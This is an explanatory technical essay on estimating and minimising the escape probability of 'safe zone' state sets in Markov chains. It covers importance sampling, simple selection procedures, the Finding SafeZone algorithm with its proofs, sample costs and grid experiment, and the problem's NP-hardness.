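With k = 250, |S| = 900, ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.05, this comes to about 8.5 million trajectories, 462 times as many as for a single set. |S|^k overcounts the sets because it treats the same states in a different order as a different set. Counting each set once reduces the requirement to about 2.7 million. A fresh test needs only 18,445 trajectories, so the larger sample makes sense mainly when simulation takes very little compute or in a proof that has to cover any search method.

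The planner needs far fewer trajectories if she searches over fewer sets. If she lists 1,000 candidate sets before collecting any data, she can replace |S|^k with 1,000, and about 53,000 trajectories are enough to choose one and estimate its escape probability to within 0.01.

### When escapes are very rare

For an escape probability around 0.05, counting the trajectories that leave the set is enough. This becomes slow when escapes are very rare or each trajectory takes a long time to produce. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a learned robot policy with a failure rate of about 0.00036. At that rate, it takes 2,800 runs on average to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100, which is roughly the number of failures needed for a standard error of 10% of the estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) note in *Failure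 Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that plain sampling may take billions of runs when the failure probability is near one in a billion.

These works estimate how often a system fails, for example by colliding. The same methods can estimate a different quantity, how often the system leaves F.

Importance sampling makes a rare event more common in simulation, then weights each occurrence to correct for the change. Suppose a rider turns off her usual route at one junction with probability 0.001. A simulator can raise that probability to 0.5 and count each escape as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of an escape. In 1,000 runs, about 500 leave the route, and the estimate is 500 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.001. The standard error is about 3% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about a million runs to match that.

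In general, the simulator draws trajectories from a changed chain with transition probabilities Q, called the proposal. Each escaping trajectory then counts with the weight

w(τ) = Π P(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / Q(sₜ, sₜ₊₁), multiplied over the steps of τ

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by N. It is right on average if the proposal can produce every escaping trajectory that the real chain can.

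The user therefore needs a simulator whose randomness she can control, and she needs to know how much her changes raise or lower the probability of each trajectory. She may not need to know the whole chain. Delecki and colleagues change only the disturbances, such as random torques on a pendulum, so they need to know how likely each disturbance is in real operation, but everything else cancels out of the weight. A planner with only a log of past rides can't use importance sampling this way, because she can't make riders turn off more often. If she knew the whole chain and it were small enough, she could use the sink instead and wouldn't need importance sampling.

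She also needs to know roughly how escapes happen. Suppose the junction has a second exit, which riders take with probability 0.002, but the simulator gives it a probability of only 0.00001. The true escape probability is then 0.003. In 99% of tests with 1,000 runs, nobody takes the second exit and the estimate is about 0.001, with a misleadingly small standard error. In most of the others, a single run with a weight of 200 raises the estimate to about 0.2. The average over many tests is correct, but almost every individual test is badly wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare failures of language models, calls this problem under-coverage and looks for a proposal that makes every kind of failure more likely by a similar factor.

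A common precaution is to draw some of the runs from the original chain. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for language models, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also uses a mixture to limit the weights when certifying sets of starting states. If a tenth of the runs come from the original chain, no weight can exceed 10, but in the example, 1,000 runs would still fail to find the missing exit about 81% of the time. The cap does allow a guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires bounded values, but the required sample size grows with the square of the cap.

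The weights are harder to control over long horizons because each weight is a product over many steps. If the real chain is 5% more likely than the proposal to take each of 300 steps, the weight is over two million. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025) cites earlier work on long-run averages in which weighting states instead of whole trajectories substantially reduced the variance.

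The best possible proposal produces only escaping trajectories, in their correct proportions. On the ticket machine, it would always go from s₀ to b and then to b₂, so every run would have the weight 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is the escape probability. Building this proposal generally requires already knowing the uₙ(s) from the backward calculation, so practical methods approach it by trial and error. The cross-entropy method runs a proposal, shifts it towards the runs that escaped, and repeats. If none of the first runs escape, the method has no runs to shift the proposal towards. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that multi-level versions avoid this problem by using a numerical score and a failure threshold, so that near misses can guide the search. For a safe zone on a grid, the score could be how close a trajectory came to the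 edge of the set.

An estimate based on different assumptions can help catch a bad proposal. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples from a version of a language model that fails more often. In one example, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. It then estimates the target model's failure rate by assuming that the logarithm of the rate changes linearly between the two models. Importance sampling on the same runs gives a second estimate without that assumption, but it can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. ALE reports the linear estimate and uses the importance sampling estimate as a check.

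## Three simple ways to pick a set, and how they fail

A user who can measure a set's escape probability still has to find sets worth measuring. Cohen and colleagues analyse three simple procedures. The first keeps the most visited states, the second keeps every state in a sample of trajectories, and the third keeps the most likely states at each time step. All three have guarantees, but each can return a set far worse than the best one.

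Below, F* is a smallest ρ-safe set, so it has k* states and an escape probability of at most ρ. The numerical examples use k* = 50, H = 20 and ρ = 0.05 unless stated otherwise.

### Keeping the most visited states

The threshold procedure keeps every state whose visit probability p(s) is at least some number β. A user with a log can estimate p(s) as the share of logged trajectories that pass through s. If she knows the chain, she can calculate p(s) with the sink method, because p(s) equals the escape probability of the set of all states except s.

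Cohen and colleagues set β = ρ/k*, which is 0.001 here, and prove that the resulting set F has an escape probability of at most 2ρ. A trajectory can escape F in two ways. It can leave F*, which happens with probability at most ρ. Or it can stay inside F* but pass through a state that the procedure rejected. F* contains at most k* rejected states, and a trajectory visits each with probability below β, so this happens with probability at most k*β. Therefore

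Δ(F) ≤ ρ + k*β = 2ρ

The escape probability can come close to this limit. Suppose 90.248% of rides from a station end at the market, 0.099% end at each of 48 shops, and the other 5% end at thousands of houses, each less popular than any shop. The smallest 0.05-safe set is the station, the market and all 48 shops. With β = 0.001, the procedure keeps only the station and the market, so the escape probability is 0.0975.

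The user doesn't know k*, so she can't set β = ρ/k*. If she can calculate escape probabilities, she can start with a high β and lower it until Δ(F) is at most 2ρ. Lowering β only adds states, and the set at β = ρ/k* is guaranteed to meet this bound, so the first set that meets it is no larger than the set at that β. If she estimates Δ(F) from samples, she has to allow for the repeated tests.

A small β does not guarantee a small escape probability, because the probabilities of many rare states can add up. *STAMINA* (Neupane, Myers and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool for analysing random systems with too many states to store. The tool stops exploring from a state when the estimated probability of reaching it falls below a threshold, and sends the lost probability to a sink. In one test, the tool was used to calculate how likely a genetic switch was to turn on by mistake within 2,100 seconds.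 With a threshold of 0.001, almost 70% of the probability ended up in the sink, so the tool could only place the answer between 0 and 0.6975. With a threshold of one in a billion, it kept 4,820 states and narrowed the range to 0.0131–0.0136. Whenever the range is too wide, the tool lowers its threshold by a factor of 1,000 and tries again.

### How large the threshold set can be

Cohen and colleagues bound the size of the set by adding up visit probabilities. A trajectory visits at most H states after the start, so the visit probabilities of all states except the start state add up to at most H. At most H/β of these states can have a visit probability of β or more. With β = ρ/k*, the bound is k*H/ρ, or 20,000 states.

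A smaller limit follows from counting the states inside and outside F* separately. At most a fraction ρ of trajectories ever leave F*, and each of those visits at most H states outside it. The average number of outside states per trajectory is therefore at most ρH, and this average equals the sum of their visit probabilities:

Σ p(s) ≤ ρH, summed over the states s outside F*

So at most ρH/β outside states can reach the threshold, which is k*H when β = ρ/k*. Even if all k* states in F* reach it too,

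|F| ≤ k* + k*H = k*(H + 1)

That is 1,050 states in place of 20,000. In general, the new limit is smaller by a factor of roughly 1/ρ.

Some processes reach the new limit exactly. Suppose 95% of rides from a station end at one of 49 equally popular shops. The other 5% follow one of 50 equally likely country lanes, each with 20 places along it. The station and the shops form the smallest 0.05-safe set, with 50 places. But every place on every lane has a visit probability of exactly 0.001, so the threshold procedure keeps all 1,050 places, 21 times as many as necessary.

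Cohen and colleagues' worst case has the same shape but more lanes. They use (1 − ρ)/β lanes, each with probability β, and k − 1 shops that share a probability of 1 − ρ. The probabilities of leaving the station then add up to 2(1 − ρ), or 1.9 when ρ = 0.05, but in any Markov chain they must add up to 1. If the shops keep their total of 1 − ρ, only ρ is left for the lanes, which is enough for ρ/β = k lanes. This gives the example above, with k(H + 1) places.

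The escape guarantee of 2ρ doesn't depend on any of this. Only the size limit changes, and it changes in the procedure's favor.

### Keeping every state in a sample

The sampling procedure draws m random trajectories and keeps every state that appears in any of them. It doesn't need visit probabilities, so it works directly from a log. Cohen and colleagues choose

m = (1/β) · ln(k*/0.005), with β = ρ/k*

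which comes to about 9,210 trajectories.

The proof builds on the one for the threshold. If a state in F* has a visit probability of at least β, the sample misses it with probability at most (1 − β)^m, which is at most 0.005/k*. F* has at most k* such states, so the sample contains all of them with probability at least 0.995. In that case, any states of F* missing from the sample have visit probabilities below β, and the earlier argument again limits the escape probability to 2ρ.

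For the size, the trajectories that stay inside F* contribute at most k* states between them, however many there are. Each of the others adds at most H states from outside. On average at most ρm trajectories leave F*, so

E[|F|] ≤ k* + ρmH

This is about 50 + 9,210 = 9,260 states. The number of sampled trajectories that leave F* is rarely far from its average of about 460, so the set has at most about 10,350 states in 99.5% of samples.

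The procedure fails when rare trajectories have little in common. If 5% of rides still followed country lanes, but there were a million lanes instead of 50, a sample of 9,210 rides would include about 460 down lanes, almost certainly all different. Each would add 20 places. The set would grow to about 9,260 places, but a future ride down a lane would almost never use one of those 460 lanes. The 9,210 extra places would lower the escape probability only from 0.05 to about 0.04998.

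The threshold procedure does well on this map because each lane's visit probability is too small for any of its places to qualify. A user with a log can get the same benefit by dropping any place that appears in only one ride. That filter does not help when there are only 50 lanes, because riders use each lane about nine times in 9,210 rides.

A smaller sample also reduces the problem. To see how small it can be, imagine drawing m + 1 trajectories, holding one back and building the set from the rest. The one held back escapes the set if it contains a state that appears in none of the others. Since any of the m + 1 could have been the one held back, the average escape probability equals the average share of trajectories that have a state to themselves. At most k* such trajectories stay inside F*, because each needs a different state of F*. The rest leave F*, and on average they make up at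 most a fraction ρ of the sample. So

E[Δ(F)] ≤ ρ + k*/(m + 1)

With 999 trajectories, the average escape probability is at most 0.10 and the average size is at most about 1,050. These are averages over samples, and an unlucky sample can do worse, so the guarantee is weaker than that of Cohen and colleagues' larger sample, which achieves 0.10 with 99.5% confidence. A user who draws the smaller sample should then measure her set on fresh trajectories.

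The same argument gives a quick warning sign: a large fraction of recorded rides that each use a side street no other recorded ride uses. For the planner who recorded 100 rides to 10,000 side streets, this would be about 99 of the 100, close to the true escape probability.

### Keeping the likeliest states at each step

The per-step procedure is for layered processes, in which no state can occur at more than one time step. For each step, it adds that step's states to the set, from most to least likely, until their total probability is at least 1 − ρ. It also includes the start state.

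The resulting set is never larger than k*. A trajectory stays inside F* with probability at least 1 − ρ, so at every step the states of F* have a total probability of at least 1 − ρ. The procedure reaches that total with as few states as possible at each step. In a layered process the steps share no states, so the resulting set can't be larger than F*.

The escape probability is the weak point. At each step, a trajectory is outside the set with probability at most ρ. Over H steps these chances add up to at most

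Δ(F) ≤ ρH

and this limit is 1 when ρ = 0.05 and H = 20, which is no guarantee at all.

Suppose a ride has 20 stages. At each stage the cyclist takes the main road with probability 0.95 and a side street with probability 0.05, regardless of her earlier choices. The procedure keeps the start and the 20 stretches of main road, because rides visit each stretch with the required probability of 0.95. But the probability of staying on the main road for the whole ride is only 0.95²⁰, so 64% of rides escape the set. The smallest 0.05-safe set has 40 places, including all but one of the side streets.

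The procedure can also fail when a ρ-safe set of the same size exists. In Cohen and colleagues' example, a fraction 1 − ρ of trajectories move among three states at every step, one common and two rare. The rest go to another part of the process and never return. At any given step, half of the trajectories that left are in a single state, which is as likely as each of the two rare ones. The procedure has to keep the common state and two others. Because it uses only the probabilities at that step, it may keep one rare state and the state from the other part. Trajectories then keep escaping through the other rare state. Cohen and colleagues show that the escape probability is at least ρH/4, or 0.25 in the numerical example. Keeping both rare states at every step would reduce it to 0.05 with the same number of states.

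One remedy is to use a stricter limit at each step, ρ/H instead of ρ. The chances of escape then add up to at most ρ, and the set has at most k*(ρ/H) states. For the ride with 20 stages, the procedure would keep all 41 places, only one more than necessary. But k*(ρ/H) can be much larger than k*(ρ). On the map with 50 country lanes, k*(0.05) is 50, while k*(0.0025) is 1,010, because a set that meets the stricter limit can leave out only two lanes.

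If states can recur at later steps, the procedure also loses its size guarantee, because it may keep different states at different steps. Cohen and colleagues then bound the size of the set only by Hk*, or 1,000 states.

### Comparing the guarantees

The table below gives the limits Cohen and colleagues published for k* = 50, H = 20 and ρ = 0.05. The last column gives the size limits derived above.

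| Procedure | Limit on escape probability | Published size limit | Size limit derived above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.10 | 20,000 | 1,050 |
| Sampling | 0.10 | Order of 3,900 | 9,260 on average |
| Per-step, layered processes only | 1.0 | 50 | 50 |

The 3,900 figure is k*H · ln k*, which leaves out a constant factor that the 9,260 figure includes, for the sample size that Cohen and colleagues use. The derived size limit is larger for sampling than for the threshold, whereas a user going by the published limits would expect sampling to give smaller sets. With the smaller sample of 999 trajectories, sampling would have about the same average size limit as the threshold.

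These are worst-case limits, and either procedure can do much better on a particular process. The threshold returns exactly the right 50 places on the map with a million lanes. The per-step guarantee is also useful when ρH is small. If ρ = 0.001 and H = 20, it limits the escape probability to 0.02 using at most k* states.

### When a simple procedure is good enough

If at least a fraction 1 − ρ of trajectories follow one route, and ρ is below one half, the threshold gives the smallest set. Each state on the route is visited with probability at least 1 − ρ, and each other state with probability at most ρ. Any threshold above ρ and up to 1 − ρ therefore keeps only the states on the route. As shown earlier, every ρ-safe set must contain these states, so none can be smaller. For example, for the cyclist with seven places in her town and ρ = 0.2, any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 returns the four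 places on her usual route.

The per-step procedure finds the smallest set when H = 1, as Cohen and colleagues note. A trajectory then has only one state after the start, so leaving out a state loses exactly the trajectories that end there. Similarly, a station manager who wants to staff the fewest exits that serve 95% of passengers can add the busiest exits until they cover 95%. The procedure already fails when H = 2, as in the ticket machine example.

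If the set can be large, the threshold may be good enough even when it returns far more than k* states. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a related idea to make learning more repeatable. Its algorithm tests which states the agent can reach with more than a negligible probability under any policy, and plans using only those. The goal is a policy close to the best possible, and a few unnecessary states do little to prevent that.

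How much extra states matter in a safe zone depends on what the user has to do with each one. A manufacturer with an automatic test can probably check 1,050 states instead of 50, but a city that has to buy a sensor for each place probably can't afford that many. The horizon H matters too, because the threshold set can be up to H + 1 times as large as the best one. At H = 300 and k* = 50, the limit is 15,050 states, which doesn't restrict the size of the set at all if the whole process has only 10,000 states.

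## The algorithm with a proven bound on both size and escape

The sampling procedure keeps every state of every trajectory it draws, so it adds the 20 places on a country lane as readily as a single shop. Cohen and colleagues fix this with an algorithm called Finding SafeZone. It draws trajectories in the same way, but keeps each one with a probability of 1 divided by the number of states it would add. The expected size of the resulting set is at most 2k*, and its escape probability is, in the worst case, 2ρ or just above.

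### The steps

The user chooses ρ, an error margin ε for the estimates, and an acceptable chance of error λ. Unlike the threshold and sampling guarantees, this algorithm's guarantee doesn't require knowing k*. A state is new if it is not yet in the set F, and new(τ) is the number of new states in a trajectory τ.

1. Start with F = {s₀}.
2. Draw a random trajectory τ and count its new states. If it has none, draw another.
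3. Keep τ with probability 1/new(τ). Otherwise, go back to step 2.
4. Add all the states of τ to F.
5. Estimate Δ(F) from a fresh sample of trajectories.
6. If the estimate is above 2ρ + ε, go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop and return F.

The algorithm always adds a trajectory with one new state, and it adds a trajectory with 20 new states with probability 1/20. A long trajectory can become more likely to be added later if the algorithm has already added some of its states from other trajectories.

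The accepted trajectories follow a new distribution, in which the probability of τ is proportional to Pr[τ]/new(τ). The user never has to calculate Pr[τ], because more probable trajectories are already drawn more often. She only has to count the new states in each trajectory and toss a weighted coin to decide whether to accept it. This technique is called rejection sampling.

If every estimate is within ε of the truth, Δ(F) is above 2ρ whenever the algorithm continues and at most 2ρ + 2ε when it stops. A user who knows the chain can calculate Δ(F) exactly with the sink method and set ε to 0. The algorithm is useful only for ρ below 0.5, because at 0.5 the stopping threshold is 1 and the algorithm returns only the start state.

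### A run on the ticket machine

For the ticket machine with six screens, with ρ = 0.3 and exact escape probabilities, the algorithm stops once Δ(F) is at most 0.6. At first F contains only s₀, and each of the three routes has two new screens, so the coin favors none of them. The first route added is the single-ticket route with probability 0.4, or either of the two season-ticket routes with probability 0.3 each.

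If the single-ticket route comes first, the escape probability falls to 0.6 and the algorithm stops with three screens. If the monthly route comes first, the escape probability is still 0.7, so the algorithm continues. The annual route would now add only one screen, b₂, because b is already in the set, while the single-ticket route would still add two. The annual route therefore has a 60% chance of being next and the single-ticket route 40%, in the ratio 0.3/1 to 0.4/2. If the annual route comes first, the same happens with the monthly and annual routes swapped.

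| Routes added | Screens | Escape probability | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ticket | 3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Both season tickets | 4 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| One season ticket, then single ticket | 5 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

The expected size is 3 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.36 + 5 × 0.24 = 3.84 screens. Without the coin, the single-ticket route would come second 57% of the time instead of 40%, and the expected size would be 3.94. The difference is small because no route here has more than two new screens.

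Comparing the expected size of 3.84 with k*(0.3), which is 5, is unfair because the algorithm can stop at an escape probability of 0.6. The smallest set for that limit has three screens.

### Why the set stays small

The proof compares F with a smallest ρ-safe set F*, which the algorithm isn't given. A state is good if it belongs to F* and bad otherwise. There are only k* good states, so F can be much larger than k* only if it contains many bad ones.

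A drawn trajectory with n new states adds all of them if the coin lets it in, which happens with probability 1/n, and none otherwise. It therefore adds one state on average, whatever n is. So for any group of trajectories, the expected number of states that a single draw adds through that group equals the probability of drawing a trajectory that is in the group and escapes F.

Apply this first to the trajectories that leave F*. Only they can add bad states, and a draw produces one with probability at most ρ, so

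E[bad states added per draw] ≤ ρ

Now take the trajectories that stay inside F*, which add only good states. A draw escapes F with probability Δ(F), and at most ρ of that probability belongs to trajectories that leave F*. The rest belongs to trajectories that stay inside it, so

E[good states added per draw] ≥ Δ(F) − ρ

While the algorithm is running, Δ(F) is above 2ρ, so a draw adds more than ρ good states on average. Bad states therefore arrive no faster than good ones on average. The algorithm can add at most k* good states in total, so it adds at most k* bad ones on average, and

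E[|F|] ≤ 2k*

Under the sampling procedure, a draw that leaves F* can add H bad states at once, so each draw adds up to ρH on average. The coin flip removes the factor of H from this bound.

In the town with 49 shops and 50 country lanes, the threshold procedure keeps all 1,050 places at ρ = 0.05. The algorithm in Finding SafeZone, given exact escape probabilities, stops after it has added 47 of the shops, which takes about 154 draws on average. Each draw adds at most 0.05 lane places on average, so the expected size is about 56 places. In about two-thirds of runs, the set contains no lanes and has 48 places and an escape probability of 0.089. No smaller set has an escape probability of 0.1 or less.

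In other towns, the algorithm returns a set almost as large as its limit of 2k*. Suppose 89.9% of rides from a station end at the market, 5.1% follow a single lane with 48 places, and 5% end at one of a million houses. The smallest 0.05-safe set is the station, the market and the lane, 50 places in all. The algorithm adds the market almost at once, which leaves an escape probability of 0.101, just above the stopping point of 0.1. It then continues until it adds the lane, which takes about 941 draws because the coin flip lets it accept the lane only one time in 48. During those draws it accepts every new house, about 47 on average. These barely lower the escape probability but bring the set to 97 places. No analysis of the same algorithm could therefore prove a factor much smaller than 2.

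A user who looked only at the final set would also miss that the station and the market alone had an escape probability of 0.101, so the size and estimated escape probability are worth recording after every addition.

### Moving the stopping point

The factor of 2 in both guarantees comes from stopping at 2ρ. If the algorithm stops at (1 + c)ρ instead, for some positive c, a draw adds at least cρ good states on average while it runs, and still at most ρ bad ones. There is then at most 1/c of a bad state for each good one, so

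E[|F|] ≤ (1 + 1/c) · k*

The limits for ρ = 0.05 and k* = 50, with exact escape probabilities, are as follows.

| c | Stopping point | Limit on expected size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 150 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 62.5 |

As c approaches 0, the size limit grows without bound, so the proof gives no useful guarantee for a user who wants to stop at ρ and compare the result with k*(ρ). She can still run the algorithm with half her target. If her target is 0.05, the algorithm then stops at 0.05 and returns a set with an expected size of at most 2 · k*(0.025). This may be a poor guarantee, because k*(0.025) can be much larger than k*(0.05). In the town with 50 lanes, k*(0.025) is 550 because a set that meets the stricter limit has to include half the lanes. The guarantee is therefore 1,100 places, which is more than the 1,050 in the town. The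 algorithm does much better there in practice, returning about 61 places on average when it stops at 0.05.

The algorithm uses ρ only to decide when to stop. A run that stops at some level T therefore satisfies the size guarantee for every ρ below T at once:

E[|F|] ≤ k*(ρ) · T / (T − ρ)

The user can choose T as the highest escape probability she can accept, without first deciding which ρ to compare with.

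### No need for a Markov chain

The proof treats a trajectory as a set of states and ignores the order in which the agent visited them. It requires only that trajectories are drawn independently from the same distribution, and it doesn't use the Markov property. The guarantee therefore still holds when merging states makes the next step depend on the past.

The algorithm also covers several agents at once. Cohen and colleagues suggest treating a group of policies as one mixed policy that picks among them at random. If it picks once per trajectory, the combined process is usually not a Markov chain, because the first few steps reveal which policy was picked. A city could still run the algorithm on a log of rides by thousands of different cyclists. If one cyclist contributed hundreds of rides, the draws would not be independent, and the city should sample cyclists first and then their rides.

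The sink calculation does need a Markov chain. For a mixture of known policies, the user can do it separately for each policy and average the results.

Without the Markov property, the task is a version of Minimum p-Union, the problem of choosing p groups of points with a small union. *Minimizing the Union* (2016), which calls it Minimum k-Union, relates it to other problems that researchers think are hard even to approximate. *The Densest k-Subhypergraph Problem* gives an algorithm that includes all p groups and keeps their union within 2√m times the smallest possible, where m is the total number of groups, so the factor is 200 for a log of 10,000 rides.

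Finding SafeZone achieves a factor of 2 on average because it may leave out twice as many rides. If the target is 95% of the rides in the log, its algorithm may stop at 90%. Relaxing both requirements is called a bi-criteria approximation. *Approximation Algorithm for Minimum p Union Under a Geometric Setting* (2022) makes a similar trade for groups that are unit squares in the plane. Its algorithm may choose slightly fewer squares than required, and their union is at most four times the smallest possible.

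### From an average to a guarantee

Even though the expected size is at most 2k*, an unlucky run can return a much larger set. In the town with the million houses, the algorithm sometimes needs several thousand draws to get the lane, and it collects hundreds of houses in the meantime. Cohen and colleagues therefore run the algorithm several times and return the smallest set.

How many runs this takes follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its average. If the average size is at most 2k*, then

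Pr[ |F| > (2 + δ) · k* ] ≤ 2 / (2 + δ)

For δ = 1/3, the right-hand side is 6/7, so each run has at least one chance in seven of returning a set with at most 7/3 · k* states. The runs are independent, so the chance that all m of them fail is at most (6/7)^m. Cohen and colleagues set m = 2 · ln(300)/δ, which comes to 35 runs, and conclude that with probability at least 0.99 the smallest set satisfies

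Δ(F) ≤ 2ρ + 2ε and |F| ≤ (2 + δ) · k*

Thirty-five runs are slightly too few for the proof, which allows a chance of 0.0033 that every set is too large, because (6/7)³⁵ is 0.0045. Using 38 runs would be enough.

Every run has to produce accurate estimates. If an estimate is too low, its run stops early with a small set that trajectories often leave, and the algorithm would select that set because it returns the smallest one. Cohen and colleagues therefore divide the allowed chance of error among the runs by setting λ = 0.01/(3m), which is about 0.000095 for m = 35 runs.

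Returning the smallest set from several runs also tends to select one with a high escape probability. On the ticket machine, a single run returns the three-screen set 40% of the time, but the smallest set from five runs is the three-screen set 92% of the time. That set has an escape probability of 0.6, the highest the guarantee allows. A manufacturer who could include a fourth screen would do better to compare all the results.

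### What it costs

Take k* = 50, H = 20, ρ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and δ = 1/3, with 35 runs. The guarantee is then an escape probability of at most 0.12 and at most 116 states. Cohen and colleagues prove that, except with a small probability, a single run needs no more than

(4k*/(λε²)) · ln(86(πk*)²/λ³) + 4Hk*/(ρλ)

trajectories. With these numbers, that is about 890 billion per run, or 31 trillion for all 35. At a million simulated trajectories per second, the whole calculation would take about a year.

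Nearly all of this is for estimating escape probabilities, and the search itself needs few trajectories. Cohen and colleagues bound the expected number of draws by Hk*/ρ, or 20,000. (The main text of their paper inverts the underlying formula, but the appendix has it right.) The size proof gives a smaller bound of k*/ρ, or 1,000, because each draw adds more than ρ good states on average and there are at most k* of them.

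The algorithm estimates Δ(F) again after every addition, each time with a fresh sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, the first estimate takes about 59,000 trajectories and the 99th takes about 105,000. The number grows because the algorithm allows a smaller chance of error in each estimate, so that the total chance of error stays below λ/4.

A run that reaches 100 states by adding them one at a time needs 99 estimates, or about 9.5 million trajectories. Since the expected size is at most 100, an average run needs at most roughly this many. The proven bound is about 94,000 times as large, for two reasons.

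| | Run that reaches 100 states | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 99 | 4.2 million |
| Trajectories per estimate | 95,000 on average | 212,000 |
| Total for one run | 9.5 million | 890 billion |

The larger factor comes from Markov's inequality. The proof needs a size that F almost never exceeds, but only F's average size is known. To keep the probability of exceeding the size to at most λ/4, the proof has to allow for a set of 4.2 million states, which is 4/λ times the average, and each state needs an estimate. The other factor, about 2.2, comes from assuming that every estimate takes as much work as the last one, which takes the most.

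For a process with 10,000 states, the set can never reach 4.2 million states, so the bound is far too pessimistic. A user can also stop any run once its set is larger than the smallest finished set. This doesn't change the final answer, because that run can no longer produce the smallest set.

In the worst case, an algorithm that learns from trajectories alone needs at least about k* of them. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a process in which each trajectory ends in one of k* − 1 states, all about equally likely. Each trajectory reveals only one of these states.

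### One test sample instead of many

Most of the remaining work is drawing a fresh sample for each estimate. The user can avoid this by drawing one test sample at the beginning, keeping it separate from the search, and using it only to decide when to stop.

Reusing a test sample on many sets normally requires a correction for the number of sets, but here each set contains the one before. For every trajectory there is therefore a first set that contains it, and the trajectory stays inside every later set. Number the sets in order and let J be the number of that first set. Then

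Δ(Fᵢ) = Pr[ J > i ]

Estimating all the escape probabilities thus means estimating the distribution of a single number, J. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the largest error anywhere in that estimate. It requires the same sample size as Hoeffding's inequality for one set, however many sets there are.

All 35 runs can share the sample if the chance of error is divided among them, which gives N = ln(2/λ)/(2ε²), or about 50,000 trajectories. The search adds at most 35 × 1,000 draws on average, for a total of about 85,000 trajectories. The guarantee on size and escape probability is unchanged.

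This works only if the test sample does not influence which states enter the set. A user with a fixed log can split it at random, search with one part and test with the other. If the search part is small, the search will have to reuse its trajectories, and the size guarantee is then relative to the best set for those recorded trajectories instead of the best set for the process.

### The experiment on a grid

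Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm on their 30-by-30 grid of 900 squares. The agent starts in the middle of the left edge and has to reach a goal in the middle of the right edge, where it stays. At each step, it has a 0.9 probability of moving one square in its chosen direction and a 0.1 probability of drifting down one square. The horizon is 300 steps. In the main comparison, the agent's policy is to go right until it reaches the last column, then go up to the goal.

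The experiment compared Finding SafeZone with the sampling procedure and a greedy procedure, using 2,000 trajectories to build the sets and another 2,000 to measure coverage. Finding SafeZone had the best coverage, at over 80% with 250 squares.

The difference was clearest for small sets. With 60 squares, the greedy procedure chose a set in disconnected pieces and covered no trajectories. Finding SafeZone covered some, because it adds complete trajectories and so always includes at least one whole route. Zero coverage is a poor result on this grid, because the straight row of 30 squares from start to goal covers the 4.7% of trajectories (0.9²⁹) that reach the goal without drifting.

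The set of 250 squares was much larger than necessary for 80% coverage. The starting row and the five rows below it form a band of 180 squares, which a trajectory leaves only if it drifts at least six rows below the start. Based on the drift probability, this band covers about 87% of trajectories, even though it includes squares that the agent almost never visits, such as those in the lower left corner. A band of eight rows, or 240 squares, would cover about 97%. Someone who knows how the grid works can therefore draw a better set by hand, but the algorithm had only the trajectories to work from.

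Cohen and colleagues present the grid as a way to build intuition, and it leaves the main claims mostly untested. They compared the procedures at equal set sizes, so the results don't show how large a set the stopping rule would produce for a given ρ. The search also had only 2,000 trajectories, while a single estimate at ε = 0.01 needs 59,000 in the sample-size example.

The comparison is also limited because it left out the threshold procedure. It included the per-step procedure, which the paper calls "greedy", but that procedure's size limit of k* holds only if no state can occur at two different steps. On the grid, the agent can reach the same square at different times, so only the weaker limit of Hk* applies, and at H = 300 that is larger than the whole grid.

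The grid experiment also doesn't test long, varied trajectories, where the coin should help most. Although the horizon is 300 steps, the agent reaches the goal after about 36 on average and then waits there. Most trajectories cross the grid by similar routes, and there are no rare routes that add many states at once. Cohen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second policy, but on the same grid with the same drift. A more informative test would vary the length of the rare trajectories and how much they overlap, and compare the results with the true k* in models small enough to calculate it.

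### Later work

Keyword searches in October 2026 found no paper from 2024 to 2026 that cites, improves or tests *Finding SafeZone*, although they may have missed a paper that mentions it only in passing. A similar name can refer to a different kind of set. For example, *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) studies a "feasible zone" of states and actions that satisfy a stated safety constraint and from which the agent can keep satisfying it. This is closer to a harmless set than to a set that trajectories rarely leave.

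Cohen and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm can improve on the two factors of 2. The town with the million houses shows that a better analysis of Finding SafeZone could not improve the size factor at the same stopping point. The algorithm would need a different rule for choosing trajectories, for example one that stops accepting houses once it is clear that each one barely lowers the escape probability.

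## Why the smallest set is hard to find, and exact search in small models

A user who knows the Markov chain can check a proposed safe zone quickly, because the sink calculation gives its exact escape probability. Finding the smallest safe zone is much harder. The grid of 900 squares has about 10²²⁹ sets of 250 squares, far too many to check one by one. Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would also efficiently solve many problems for which decades of research have found no efficient algorithm. Exact search is still possible in small models.

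### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or the cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has evidence that an efficient algorithm can check. One such question is whether a given chain has a ρ-safe set with at most k states. The set is the evidence, and the sink calculation checks it.

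A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. If the problem also belongs to NP, it is NP-complete. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists. Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by reduction, which means translating a known NP-hard problem into it.

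NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so the smallest set can still be easy to find in many models. It also doesn't rule out efficient algorithms that find a set somewhat larger than the smallest.

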